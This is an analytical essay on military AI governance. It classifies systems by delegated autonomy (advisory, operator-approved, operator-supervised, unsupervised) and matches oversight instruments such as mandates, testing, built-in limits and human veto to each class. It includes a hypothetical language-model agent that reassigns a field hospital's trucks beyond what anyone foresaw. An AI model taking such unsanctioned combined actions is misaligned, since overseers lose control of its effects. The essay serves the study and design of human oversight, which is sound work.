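# Matching governance instruments to levels of delegated autonomy in military AI systems

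## What is delegated to a military AI system and what can govern it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise, predict, recommend or plan, for tasks that people would otherwise do using their own judgement. Weapons are only a part of it. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, a 2024 book chapter on human factors, lists personnel management, maintenance, logistics, cyber defence and reconnaissance as well as warfighting. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) point out in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that not every autonomous weapon contains AI.

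The most important consideration in governing a military AI system is how much people have delegated to it. *Delegated autonomy* means the decisions that a system may make and carry out without a person making each one. A program that marks a suspicious vehicle on an analyst's screen has none, because it only supplies information and a person decides how to act on it. A ship's gun that opens fire on incoming missiles by itself has a good deal of autonomy, but only over a very narrow task. A *governance instrument* is any rule, procedure or technical measure that limits, checks or assigns responsibility for what a system does. Instruments have to fit the level of delegation because they impose burdens such as delay. Human approval before each shot takes seconds that a ship under missile attack may not have, whereas a supply planner loses little by waiting an hour for a signature.

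"Decision" is shorthand when applied to software. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues that autonomous weapons execute deterministic and probabilistic processes and are not agents. Saying that a system decides means that the outcome becomes fixed at a point where no person fixes it.

### The steps of a strike

Armed forces call the sequence of tasks that ends in an attack the *kill chain*, and they divide it into different steps. Five are enough to describe it here: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. Suppose the target is an enemy air-defence vehicle parked beside a village.

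Finding the vehicle requires noticing it in a stream of sensor data. Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and it runs AI analysis on live video, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Militaries hand this step to software mainly because human analysts cannot keep up with that volume of data.

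The next step is to identify what the object is, such as an air-defence vehicle or a farmer's lorry, and whose it is. Automatic target recognition, software that matches sensor images to learned or stored patterns, is already routine in Ukraine. It outputs a label, often with a confidence score, and a wrong label carries over into every later step.

Deciding means choosing whether to attack, with which weapon and when, taking the villagers into account. Software can rank targets, pair each one with a weapon in range and propose a time. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone involves three to six people, including a commander who makes the final decision. Schraagen describes planned targeting as a process that may occupy hundreds of people for months. The decision to attack therefore consists of many smaller ones, and software can take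 over several of them without anyone having decided to delegate the strike.

The strike itself consists of flying to the target, homing in on it and detonating. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further and selects its own targets without contact with an operator. It is unclear how much further it goes, because the description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and CSIS calls the drone fully autonomous after writing that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy at this level.

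In assessment, the last step in the sequence, analysts compare images from before and after the strike, judge whether the vehicle is out of action and what else the blast damaged, and recommend for or against a second strike. Software can compare the images. Errors here are easy to overlook because no weapon is in the air, but a false report that the vehicle survived may lead to another weapon being fired towards the same village.

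The same analysis applies where there is no weapon. Supplying a brigade with fuel for the next three days involves forecasting consumption, spotting the shortfall, choosing depots and routes, ordering the trucks out and checking that the fuel arrived. Software might only draft the schedule, or it might send the orders to the depots itself. A bad plan can strand a unit or put a convoy on a mined road, so this delegation needs governing too, but a person usually has hours to read the plan and reject it.

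### Automation, autonomy and open-ended tasks

An automated system gives a fixed response to a fixed kind of input. A system becomes autonomous when it adapts its behaviour to conditions that nobody specified individually. Wood illustrates the difference with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold an office at 72°F. A more advanced one senses how warm the occupant feels, learns to allow for clothing and sunlight, and turns the temperature down when he wears a thick sweater, for reasons he cannot readily see. The change from automation to autonomy is gradual, and a single weapon may steer autonomously while its release mechanism remains purely automatic.

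How much autonomy a weapon is given is separate from how sophisticated its software is. The Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships at close range, date from the 1970s and use no AI. Once a crew switches one on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits set by the operators, including friendly craft. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The guns clearly meet this definition. NATO's definition also mentions acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation, and Schraagen finds that the guns meet it only if programmed specifications count as knowledge. The US definition is the better guide to governance because it concerns what the system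 can do. How the software works matters more for testing.

Controlling a *language-model agent* is a different problem from controlling a *fixed-function* program. Target recognition is fixed-function because it takes an image and returns a label, and its developers can list the possible labels beforehand. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as databases and messaging systems, and running it in a cycle: given a goal, the model writes out a next step, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and plans again. This kind of work is an *open-ended task*, meaning that the system plans its own steps toward a goal.

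If such an agent is given the brigade's fuel problem, it may query the stocks, find a shortfall, message a second depot and reassign trucks that a field hospital was counting on. Its permissions may cover each step even though nobody foresaw the combination. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for military work in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. According to Just Security, it is unclear where that would fall among the Pentagon's categories, which describe weapons. Open-endedness and delegated autonomy also vary independently. An agent that plans freely but only gives a draft to a staff officer leaves the decision with the officer, whereas the Phalanx does no planning but fires by itself.

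### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate mostly sorts systems using three phrases. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete its action without a human decision. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but someone watching can override it. People are *out of the loop* (some writers say "off the loop") when they cannot guide or stop the system once it is under way.

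The phrases are useful for a first sorting but too coarse for choosing safeguards. One reason is that they often describe how a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run the whole mission alone. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya arises for the same reason. Its manufacturer describes the drone as directed by a human operator, while a 2021 UN report led some analysts to conclude that forces there had used it without any link to an operator.

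A second weakness of "in the loop" is that it doesn't specify when the person decided or how much the decision covered. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A human selected the target, but the drones would now have to search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and it is doubtful that the original approval covers this.

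The label "on the loop" also leaves out how much time a supervisor has to intervene. It covers both a supervisor with four seconds to stop an engagement and one with four minutes, though only the second is much of a safeguard. Even ample time guarantees little, because an operator may, as Wood observes, press the release button without understanding either the situation or the machine's limits.

CSIS raises the further difficulty of where to draw the loop. If command software fuses the sensor feeds, picks the targets and assigns the drones, a loop drawn around each drone leaves out target selection. The paper urges the United States to adopt autonomy faster, but its point about definitions also holds for readers who want slower adoption.

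Systems described as "out of the loop" are the hardest case because the phrase suggests that control has ended. Wood argues that a commander who sets the kinds of target, the area and the duration beforehand has exercised control, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. By the same reasoning, if the smart thermostat chills a visitor with a medical condition, the owner is at fault for forgetting the visitor when setting it. However, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a 2026 advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit.

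Both views can be right, depending on where the weapon is used. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them. When it searches over open sea for one hour, its users know nearly everything that matters about what it might strike, except which radar it will hit. Over a crowded city, they know much less, even with the same settings. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith, and shows that control in advance is possible but not how often armed forces achieve it. Choosing safeguards therefore requires finer categories than phrases such as "human in the loop" provide, based on who decides and whether a person can intervene in time.

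### The instruments, in the order in which they act

Some instruments apply mainly before a system is used. A *mandate* explicitly states a system's permitted purpose, targets, area, duration and conditions, and when it must stop or request human input. *Test and evaluation* uses trials, simulation and analysis to measure how a system behaves, both before and after it enters service. *Formal approval* is a responsible authority's decision to let a system go into development, service or a particular operation. It can draw on the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. For certain autonomous weapons, the United States adds a *senior review* by high defence officials.

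Other instruments govern the system at the moment it acts. *Access control* limits who may activate or change a system, and which data, tools and weapons it can reach. For example, a planning agent with no connection to the depots' ordering system can draft orders but cannot send them. An *architectural constraint* is a limit built into hardware or software that the system cannot exceed. A drone whose firing circuit is disabled outside a set area cannot fire there, even if it identifies a target with high confidence. *Human supervision* gives a person the information, time and means to approve, correct or stop what the system is doing. These measures depend on one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that, under the US directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set bounds must break off or obtain new input from an operator. That rule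 requires a mandate that states the bounds, a built-in limit that enforces them and an operator who can respond.

*Monitoring in service* comes after use. It means keeping records of what the system did and comparing them with the mandate and the test results. Investigators need those records after an *unintended engagement*, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Monitoring also leads back to testing, because the directive requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example because it has kept learning from data.

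Governments agree on much of this list. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It asks for transparent documentation, rigorous testing throughout a system's life and safeguards against failure. Applying it is harder, and Afina and Persi Paoli complain that efforts to govern military AI consistently leave out the specifics of how to implement the rules.

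### The legal minimum

The law of war (international humanitarian law) sets minimum rules for any attack, whatever governance instruments an armed force chooses. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed.

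The air-defence vehicle beside the village is a lawful target, but if a school bus stops next to it, the expected harm changes and the rule on precautions calls for reassessing the attack. A weapon beyond radio contact cannot receive new orders, so its users must plan for this in advance. They can choose a time and place where no bus will come, or fit the weapon with a reliable way to recognise the change and break off the attack. If they can do neither, they cannot lawfully use it there.

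Responsibility stays with people throughout. The law places its duties on states and individuals, and the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states adopted in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, hold that accountability cannot pass to machines. The convention's expert group has since drafted elements of a possible new instrument. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), restates the three rules for lethal autonomous weapons and adds a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The Red Cross committee wanted its contents kept as a baseline. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) calls the definition of these weapons essential and asks states not to narrow it.

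States disagree about whether the existing rules suffice. Russia says they do, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. A majority of the governments at the convention's review conference in November 2026 replied that the laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. The conference works by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding.

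For now, most of the detail beyond the legal minimum has to come from national rules. The best-known of these is Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered to be updated within 90 days. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December, so the version of 25 January 2023 remains the public text.

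## Assigning a system to an autonomy class

An *autonomy class* groups systems, or modes of one system, by who decides and whether a person can intervene in time. Four classes cover the range. An *advisory system* supplies information or recommendations, and a person decides and acts. An *operator-approved system* acts only after a person has selected or approved the target or action. An *operator-supervised system* selects and acts by itself, but a person can stop it before it causes unacceptable harm. An *unsupervised system* selects and acts by itself within preset limits, and no person can intervene in time. These names are working labels, not official terms, but each has near equivalents in published schemes.

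### From functions to a class

A hypothetical counter-battery system tracks incoming shells to find the enemy gun that fired them, then directs friendly artillery to fire back. Classing it starts with listing its functions. A radar detects the shells, software calculates the launch point, a program picks a howitzer and a number of rounds, and the howitzer aims and fires. Software calculates the launch point in every operating mode because no human could do it fast enough, so calling the whole system "automated" would not tell a reader who decides to fire.

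The next step is to ask, for each function, who selects the target or the action. If the software displays coordinates and an officer telephones the gun crew, the system is advisory. If the officer picks a launch point on the screen and the howitzer aims and fires by itself, the system is operator-approved. Selecting means choosing the particular target. If an officer switches on automatic fire against enemy guns and the system later chooses which gun to shell, the system has selected the target.

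If the system selects the target, the third step is to ask whether a person can intervene in time. Suppose the howitzer fires after a ten-second countdown unless the officer cancels. The only good reason to cancel is that the launch point is near a village or a friendly unit, and checking this on the map takes forty seconds. The officer can't make an informed decision before the howitzer fires, so this mode is unsupervised. A two-minute countdown would make it operator-supervised, though the enemy gun might drive off in the meantime. The test should use the time a trained operator needs under difficult conditions, such as several alarms at once, rather than the time given in the manual.

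The fourth step is to judge how open-ended the task is. A useful test is whether the developers can list in advance every action the system can take. For the counter-battery system, they can. If the army replaced the gun-picking program with a language-model agent and told it to silence the artillery north of the river, they could not, because the agent might redirect a reconnaissance drone or move ammunition away from another battery. If an officer still approves every step, the class stays the same, but the record should read "operator-approved, open-ended", because the officer may approve each step without noticing their combined effect.

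Finally, the whole system takes the class of the most autonomous mode that it can be switched to or can enter by itself, for instance after losing its radio link. Even if a battery runs its system in advisory mode all year, the system is classed as unsupervised if anyone in the unit can turn on the ten-second countdown, which a crew under fire has a strong reason to do.

The US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar rule. The Department of Defense treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. The working rule is stricter because it depends on what the switch allows rather than on what is intended. Just Security argues for considering how armed forces choose to use a weapon as well as what it can do, since some weapons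 that could operate alone are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The argument is sound for daily operation, where the rules can follow the mode in use, but approval and testing happen before anyone knows which mode a frightened crew will choose. An armed force that wants the lower class for the whole system can have the manufacturer remove the higher mode.

### The schemes behind the four classes

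In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In its best-known wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. The top four levels differ mainly in what people learn after the computer has acted, which matters to investigators but comes too late to stop a shell that has been fired.

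A single level cannot describe a system that operates its sensors on its own but leaves firing to people. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In its advisory mode, the counter-battery system scores high on the first two functions and low on the other two. The first step of the procedure above comes from this model.

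Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, defined five levels of human control over targeting, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list with slight changes. At the first level, a human engages with and selects targets and initiates any attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects targets and a human must approve them. At the fourth, the program selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override it, and at the fifth, it does both without human involvement. Sharkey's original fourth level gives the human only a restricted time to veto. "Retains the power to override" sounds more reassuring, but both wordings could describe a system that gives the supervisor ten seconds to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini want to use the levels in if-then rules, where the mission, the place and the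 way the weapon performs its task determine how much human control the law requires.

Sharkey's scale also shows a weakness in the advisory class. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets from a program has formally delegated nothing. But Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warns that people tend to accept the top-ranked target unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. The cause is *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence. Advisory systems can therefore differ considerably in how much they influence the decision, so the record should state whether the software only displays information or recommends an action.

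Directive 3000.09 has two basic categories. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service instead separates supervised weapons from lethal autonomous ones and matches its three categories to the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Under the directive's wording, however, a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can stop it. Definitions of the loop phrases also vary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites one that reserves "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force without any human input, which, read literally, excludes every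 weapon that a person has to switch on.

The directive leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so most advisory software has no category in it. Its definitions may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an annual review of the directive in addition to the update. Any class assigned under the directive should be recorded with the version used. The definitions here are from January 2023.

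For language-model agents, the closest scheme comes from outside the military. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sets five levels by the user's role. It illustrates them with one agent given the same request at each level, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. When the user is an *operator*, the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. A *consultant* comments and can pause the work but may have no means of taking control. An *approver* is involved only when the stakes are high, and an *observer* watches and can do little more than trigger an emergency stop.

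Two of this scheme's terms could mislead a military reader. An agent with an "approver" takes most of its steps without asking, so it is not equivalent to an operator-approved system. A "user" can also be another AI agent. If a planning agent signs off the work of a targeting agent, the system has an approver under this scheme even though no person has approved anything. For the four working classes, only a person counts as a user.

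Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools can have little autonomy if it stops for approval at every step. This distinction supports recording open-endedness separately from the autonomy class.

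Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn a similar distinction into an approval procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. A reviewer first rates what the agent is technically able to do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps the autonomy that the company may allow it, from A1 to A5. A risk assessment is then used to decide whether to set the level lower, and an application too risky even for A1 goes back for redesign. At A1 the agent does a single bounded task when a person calls it, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or a way to limit the damage. At A4 people set goals and limits but no longer watch each step, and at A5 they set only policy. Zheng and colleagues class a change to a code repository as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A missile strike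 is also irreversible, so a weapon could hardly qualify for A3 on grounds of reversibility.

The table shows how the schemes correspond. The match is approximate in places, mainly because several schemes have no criterion for whether a veto comes in time.

| Scheme | Advisory | Operator-approved | Operator-supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 2–4 | Level 5 | Level 6, if the veto time suffices | Levels 7–10, and 6 if it does not |
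| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High automation of information functions only | Person selects, system carries out | System selects and carries out, with a usable veto | The same, without a usable veto |
| Sharkey | Levels 1–2, if people also carry out the attack | Level 3, and 1–2 if the weapon homes in by itself | Level 4, if the veto time suffices | Level 5, and 4 if it does not |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly outside its scope | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous weapons |
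| Loop phrases | No separate phrase | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Collaborator, for steps in a plan the user approved | Consultant or approver; observer, if the emergency stop works in time | Observer, if it does not |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2, and A1 if the tool only returns information | A3 with approval of each action, and A1 if the tool acts | A3 without such approval | A4 and A5 |

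### A missile that locks on after launch

Crews launch some homing missiles before the seeker has found a target. The missiles fly to an area, switch on the seeker and home in on what it detects. No one can recall most of them after launch. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that the only targets in view when the seeker activates are those an operator selected.

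An operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular flotilla or tank formation. A general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. If a frigate fires at a flotilla of three warships 60 kilometres away, a missile travelling at 250 metres per second takes four minutes to arrive. Ships sailing at 30 knots can move about 3.7 kilometres in that time, so the seeker has to search a circle of roughly that radius. If the circle holds only the three warships, the missile passes the test whichever of them it hits. If a merchant ship is crossing the circle, the seeker might have to choose between a target that the crew selected and a ship that it did not. If the crew fires along a shipping lane at any frigate of a certain type, nobody has selected a target, and the same missile is unsupervised.

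The test has two weaknesses. "Maximise the probability" sets no minimum, so a crew that does its best with poor information may pass. It is also unclear how long a group remains discrete once its members scatter, as with the dispersed tank formation.

These missiles are also hard to classify under the rule about the most autonomous mode, because the hardware does not distinguish the permitted use from the shot up the shipping lane. Applied rigidly, the rule would class all of them as unsupervised. It is more sensible to apply the rule to the settings that designers built in and treat other uses as misuse. The lower class then depends entirely on the launch procedure, which the armed force has to write down, teach and enforce.

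### A loitering munition with target recognition

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If it uses recognition software to find targets, its autonomy class depends on what happens between recognizing a target and diving at it.

If the munition sends a picture and waits for an operator to confirm, it is operator-approved. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that operators flew by hand until the final dive, also belong in this class. According to Just Security, the munition's guidance could pursue a selected target even after the data link failed. This does not change the classification, because a person had already chosen the target.

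If the munition dives unless someone aborts, its class depends on whether the operator has enough time to intervene. A dive from 900 metres up at 60 metres per second lasts fifteen seconds. If the video arrives two seconds late and the munition takes three seconds to break off, the operator has ten seconds to look and decide. That may be enough for an operator watching one munition over open ground, but not for one watching eight. Increasing the number of munitions per operator can therefore move a system from the supervised to the unsupervised class with no change to the software.

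The third possibility is that jamming cuts the link before the munition has found a target. The munition keeps its class if it then flies home or crashes harmlessly. But if it keeps searching, it is unsupervised from that moment, and under the rule about modes the whole system is classed as unsupervised, however rarely the link fails.

The extra risks of such loitering munitions justify classing them separately from ordinary guided missiles, though Schraagen doubts that the distinction is useful. He notes that "target selection" can mean picking a target after activation or specifying beforehand, in software, what counts as a target. People always do the specifying for both weapons, so he considers both to be under human control and sees no difference in kind between them. But a specification describes a type of object, and a person or software still has to judge whether the vehicle below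 fits it. When software makes that judgement, a tractor that resembles a rocket launcher can become a target without anyone having looked at it. Schraagen himself grants that general target classes produce more false positives, and that wide search areas endanger more bystanders where people live.

### Software that assigns targets to many drones

Command software could merge the sensor feeds of a whole sector, list forty enemy vehicles and assign a drone to each. Each drone would fly only to its assigned target. If each drone is examined separately, it looks operator-approved, with the software in the operator's role.

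CSIS wants to close this gap. It starts from the directive's test, which depends on what a system can do, not what it is made of. Software that decides what to strike and when, and then sends the drones, selects and engages targets, so CSIS concludes that the software is itself a weapon system. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage, whether "embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". CSIS also finds support in the June 2026 memorandum, which treats AI as a layered stack of technologies and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. The gap matters because, by CSIS's figures, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

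The proposal's main weakness is its breadth. CSIS says the directive would then cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That scope goes well beyond selecting and engaging targets, and could include the program that schedules fuel trucks for the attack. Software that needs other safeguards would overwhelm an approval process built for weapons.

A second objection is that the definition describes a future system. CSIS itself writes that in Ukraine a commander still decides whether to engage, and that software will "soon" act without one. As long as people choose the targets, command software is advisory and falls outside both the old definition and the new one. This is true, but it doesn't address bulk approval. An officer who accepts forty pairings with one click after half a minute has had less than a second for each, so in practice the software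 has selected the targets, even though the officer formally approved them.

The current text may also already cover the case. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target assigned by software is not one that "an operator" selected, and the drones do not qualify as semi-autonomous even when each is examined alone. The directive also takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has defined it as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, personnel and services they need. Command software fits easily under related equipment. On this reading, the Pentagon needs only to state how its existing definitions apply. Just Security, which expects autonomy to move from single weapons into a mesh of connected platforms, similarly recommends clarifying the categories without overhauling them.

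The narrower reading is better, and it gives the result CSIS wants when classing a system. The class applies to the whole chain from sensor to explosion, including the software that connects the parts. If that software assigns and launches drones with no person choosing the targets, the chain is operator-supervised or unsupervised, depending on whether anyone can stop the drones in time. A program that only schedules fuel trucks is classed separately, and the weapons rules don't apply to it.

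### The objection to numbered levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejects numbered levels of autonomy. A task force of the board, which gives the US defence secretary independent advice, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on such levels and found them of little help to designers, and even counterproductive. The studies focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also wrongly implied that machines come in discrete levels of intelligence and that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. For example, no single level describes the flight of a reconnaissance drone that follows its route alone, waits for a person to decide what to photograph, and flies home alone when the link fails.

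The board proposed replacing levels with a framework that assigns each cognitive function to a person or the computer, separately for each mission phase and level of command, and makes the trade-offs visible. The framework had some influence, and Bornstein (2015) was still presenting it to industry three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

The engineer David Kaber, as Schraagen reports, goes further than the board and argues that autonomy has no levels at all. For Kaber, a system is autonomous only if it can sustain itself in its environment, act without help and set its own goals, so "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. Schraagen objects on practical grounds that this definition excludes every weapon now in service and leaves countless "highly automated" weapons, which are just as lethal, without a category.

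Experimental evidence partly answers the board's criticism that levels neglect how the human-machine team performs. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies of people working with automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This problem was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. The degree of automation therefore does predict the team's performance. The finding also strengthens Sharkey's warning about ranked lists, because the step from analysis to recommendation lies inside the advisory class. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key choice in designing autonomous systems.

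The complaint about intelligence applies less to schemes that classify systems by the human role. The first version of Directive 3000.09 appeared in November 2012, four months after the board's report, and its categories depend on what the operator does rather than on the machine's intelligence. The user roles of Feng and colleagues also depend on what the human does.

Designers and regulators also need different things. An engineer can divide the work function by function without classifying the system as a whole, but an official deciding whether a weapon requires a special review must answer yes or no, which requires a threshold. Both needs can be met by making the function-by-function list first, deriving the class from it, and keeping both on file. The board's point about mission phases still counts against any single label, including the four used here. A drone that is unsupervised for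 the last two minutes of a three-hour flight gets the same label as one that operates unsupervised all day, and only the list of functions and modes shows the difference.

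## Choosing instruments for each class and giving the reasons

Classifying a system is useful only if it helps an armed force decide which safeguards to write, build and enforce. The central rule is that the less a person does at the moment of action, the more the safeguards set up beforehand must do. Much depends on an officer's judgement when that officer approves every target, and on the mandate, the tests and the limits built into the machine when nobody can intervene. The case for this rule has four premises, and the fourth is open to serious doubt.

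### Why safeguards move earlier

Suppose the counter-battery system places an enemy gun at the edge of a village, 300 metres from its true position. The first premise is that every system makes some errors like this, and that an error kills nobody if it is caught before the howitzer fires.

The second premise is that people can catch an error only if they have enough time and information to notice it. An officer who approves each target looks at the map, sees the village and refuses. In the two-minute mode, the officer can still cancel if no other alarm comes in, but in the ten-second mode, the howitzer fires before the officer can cancel.

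The third premise is that if no person can catch the error at that point, an earlier safeguard or a mechanism in the machine has to. Monitoring afterwards may improve the next mission, but it can't recall the shells. For the ten-second mode, the army could run trials to measure how far the calculated launch points lie from the real ones. If 99 in 100 fall within 400 metres, and shells may land 200 metres from their aim point, the mandate can forbid automatic fire within 600 metres of any village. A lock in the fire-control software can then block every target inside that margin. Both measures are needed, because the trials provide the evidence for the 600-metre limit and the lock enforces it in the software.

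A simple formula shows how the safeguards trade off. If a system meets *n* civilian vehicles, wrongly labels a share *e* of them as targets, and a safeguard catches a share *c* of those errors in time, the system attacks about *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) civilian vehicles. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 vehicles and an error rate of 1 percent, the system mislabels ten. It attacks two of them if a reviewer catches eight errors in ten, five if a supervisor catches half, and all ten if nobody is watching. To get back to two with nobody watching, the armed force needs software that errs a fifth as often, an area with a fifth of the civilian traffic, or a built-in limit that blocks eight errors in ten.

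The formula also shows where the second premise could mislead. If the software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, a tired officer reviewing a grainy thermal image may make the same mistake, so reviewers may catch far fewer than eight in ten errors. An operator-approved system with a poor reviewer needs almost as much testing as an unsupervised one. Only trials of the software and operator together can measure the real catch rate.

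Official guidance supports the shift. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the Pentagon's test teams, describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety. Removing that layer moves responsibility "from the user to the designer, developer, and tester". Zheng and colleagues describe the same shift in the oil industry. They expect that at level A4 of their scheme, where people no longer watch each step, failures will come more often from faulty design or specification than from faulty execution. Both sources base their claims on how such systems work, without measuring the shift.

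The fourth premise is that the earlier safeguards can catch what a person would have caught. The same guidebook gives several reasons to doubt this. Proving a system safe means proving that it has no hazards, which is much harder than finding one. Operators spend years learning to avoid danger, and engineers would have to build all of that knowledge into the design. Opaque AI components may behave in unknown ways in untested scenarios, and adversaries hide the data about their behaviour that realistic tests would need.

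When this premise fails, the argument does not justify delegation, and the armed force should choose a lower class or a narrower mandate. The guidebook gives the example of a system that commanders badly want for an operation, although it has misbehaved several times and has not been tested in some of the expected conditions. Using it immediately might save lives. If the system has a mode that requires operator approval, the commander can use that mode. Otherwise, the commander can restrict the system to the conditions covered by the trials.

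This dependence on testing explains why, after the White House ordered a quick update of Directive 3000.09, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would mitigate the risks of a revision that compresses testing or curtails human judgement. A revision that did both would reduce human judgement while weakening testing, the main substitute for it.

### The instruments class by class

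In the table, "main" marks an instrument whose failure would probably let an error reach the target. "Supports" marks one that reduces errors or limits their effects, and a system usually needs these too. Human supervision has two rows because approving an action and stopping one are different tasks.

| Instrument | Advisory | Operator-approved | Operator-supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
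| Mandate | Supports | Supports | Main: it replaces the human choice of each target | Main: it contains the last human decision about what to attack |
| Access control | Main: advice cannot turn into action without a connection to weapons or orders | Supports | Supports | Supports before launch; cannot work afterwards without a link |
| Architectural constraint | Supports | Supports | Supports | Main: nothing else can stop a wrongful attack after launch |
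| Test and evaluation | Supports | Supports | Main: it shows how many errors the supervisor will face | Main: nobody can correct an error that the trials missed |
| Human approval of each action | Main: nothing happens until a person acts on the advice | Main: a person can reject a wrong target before release | Cannot work: the system acts without waiting | Cannot work: the system acts without waiting |
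| Human power to stop | Not needed | Supports, if the weapon can still break off | Main: it is the last chance to catch an error | Cannot work: nobody can intervene in time |
| Formal approval | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| Monitoring in service | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports, often only after the mission |

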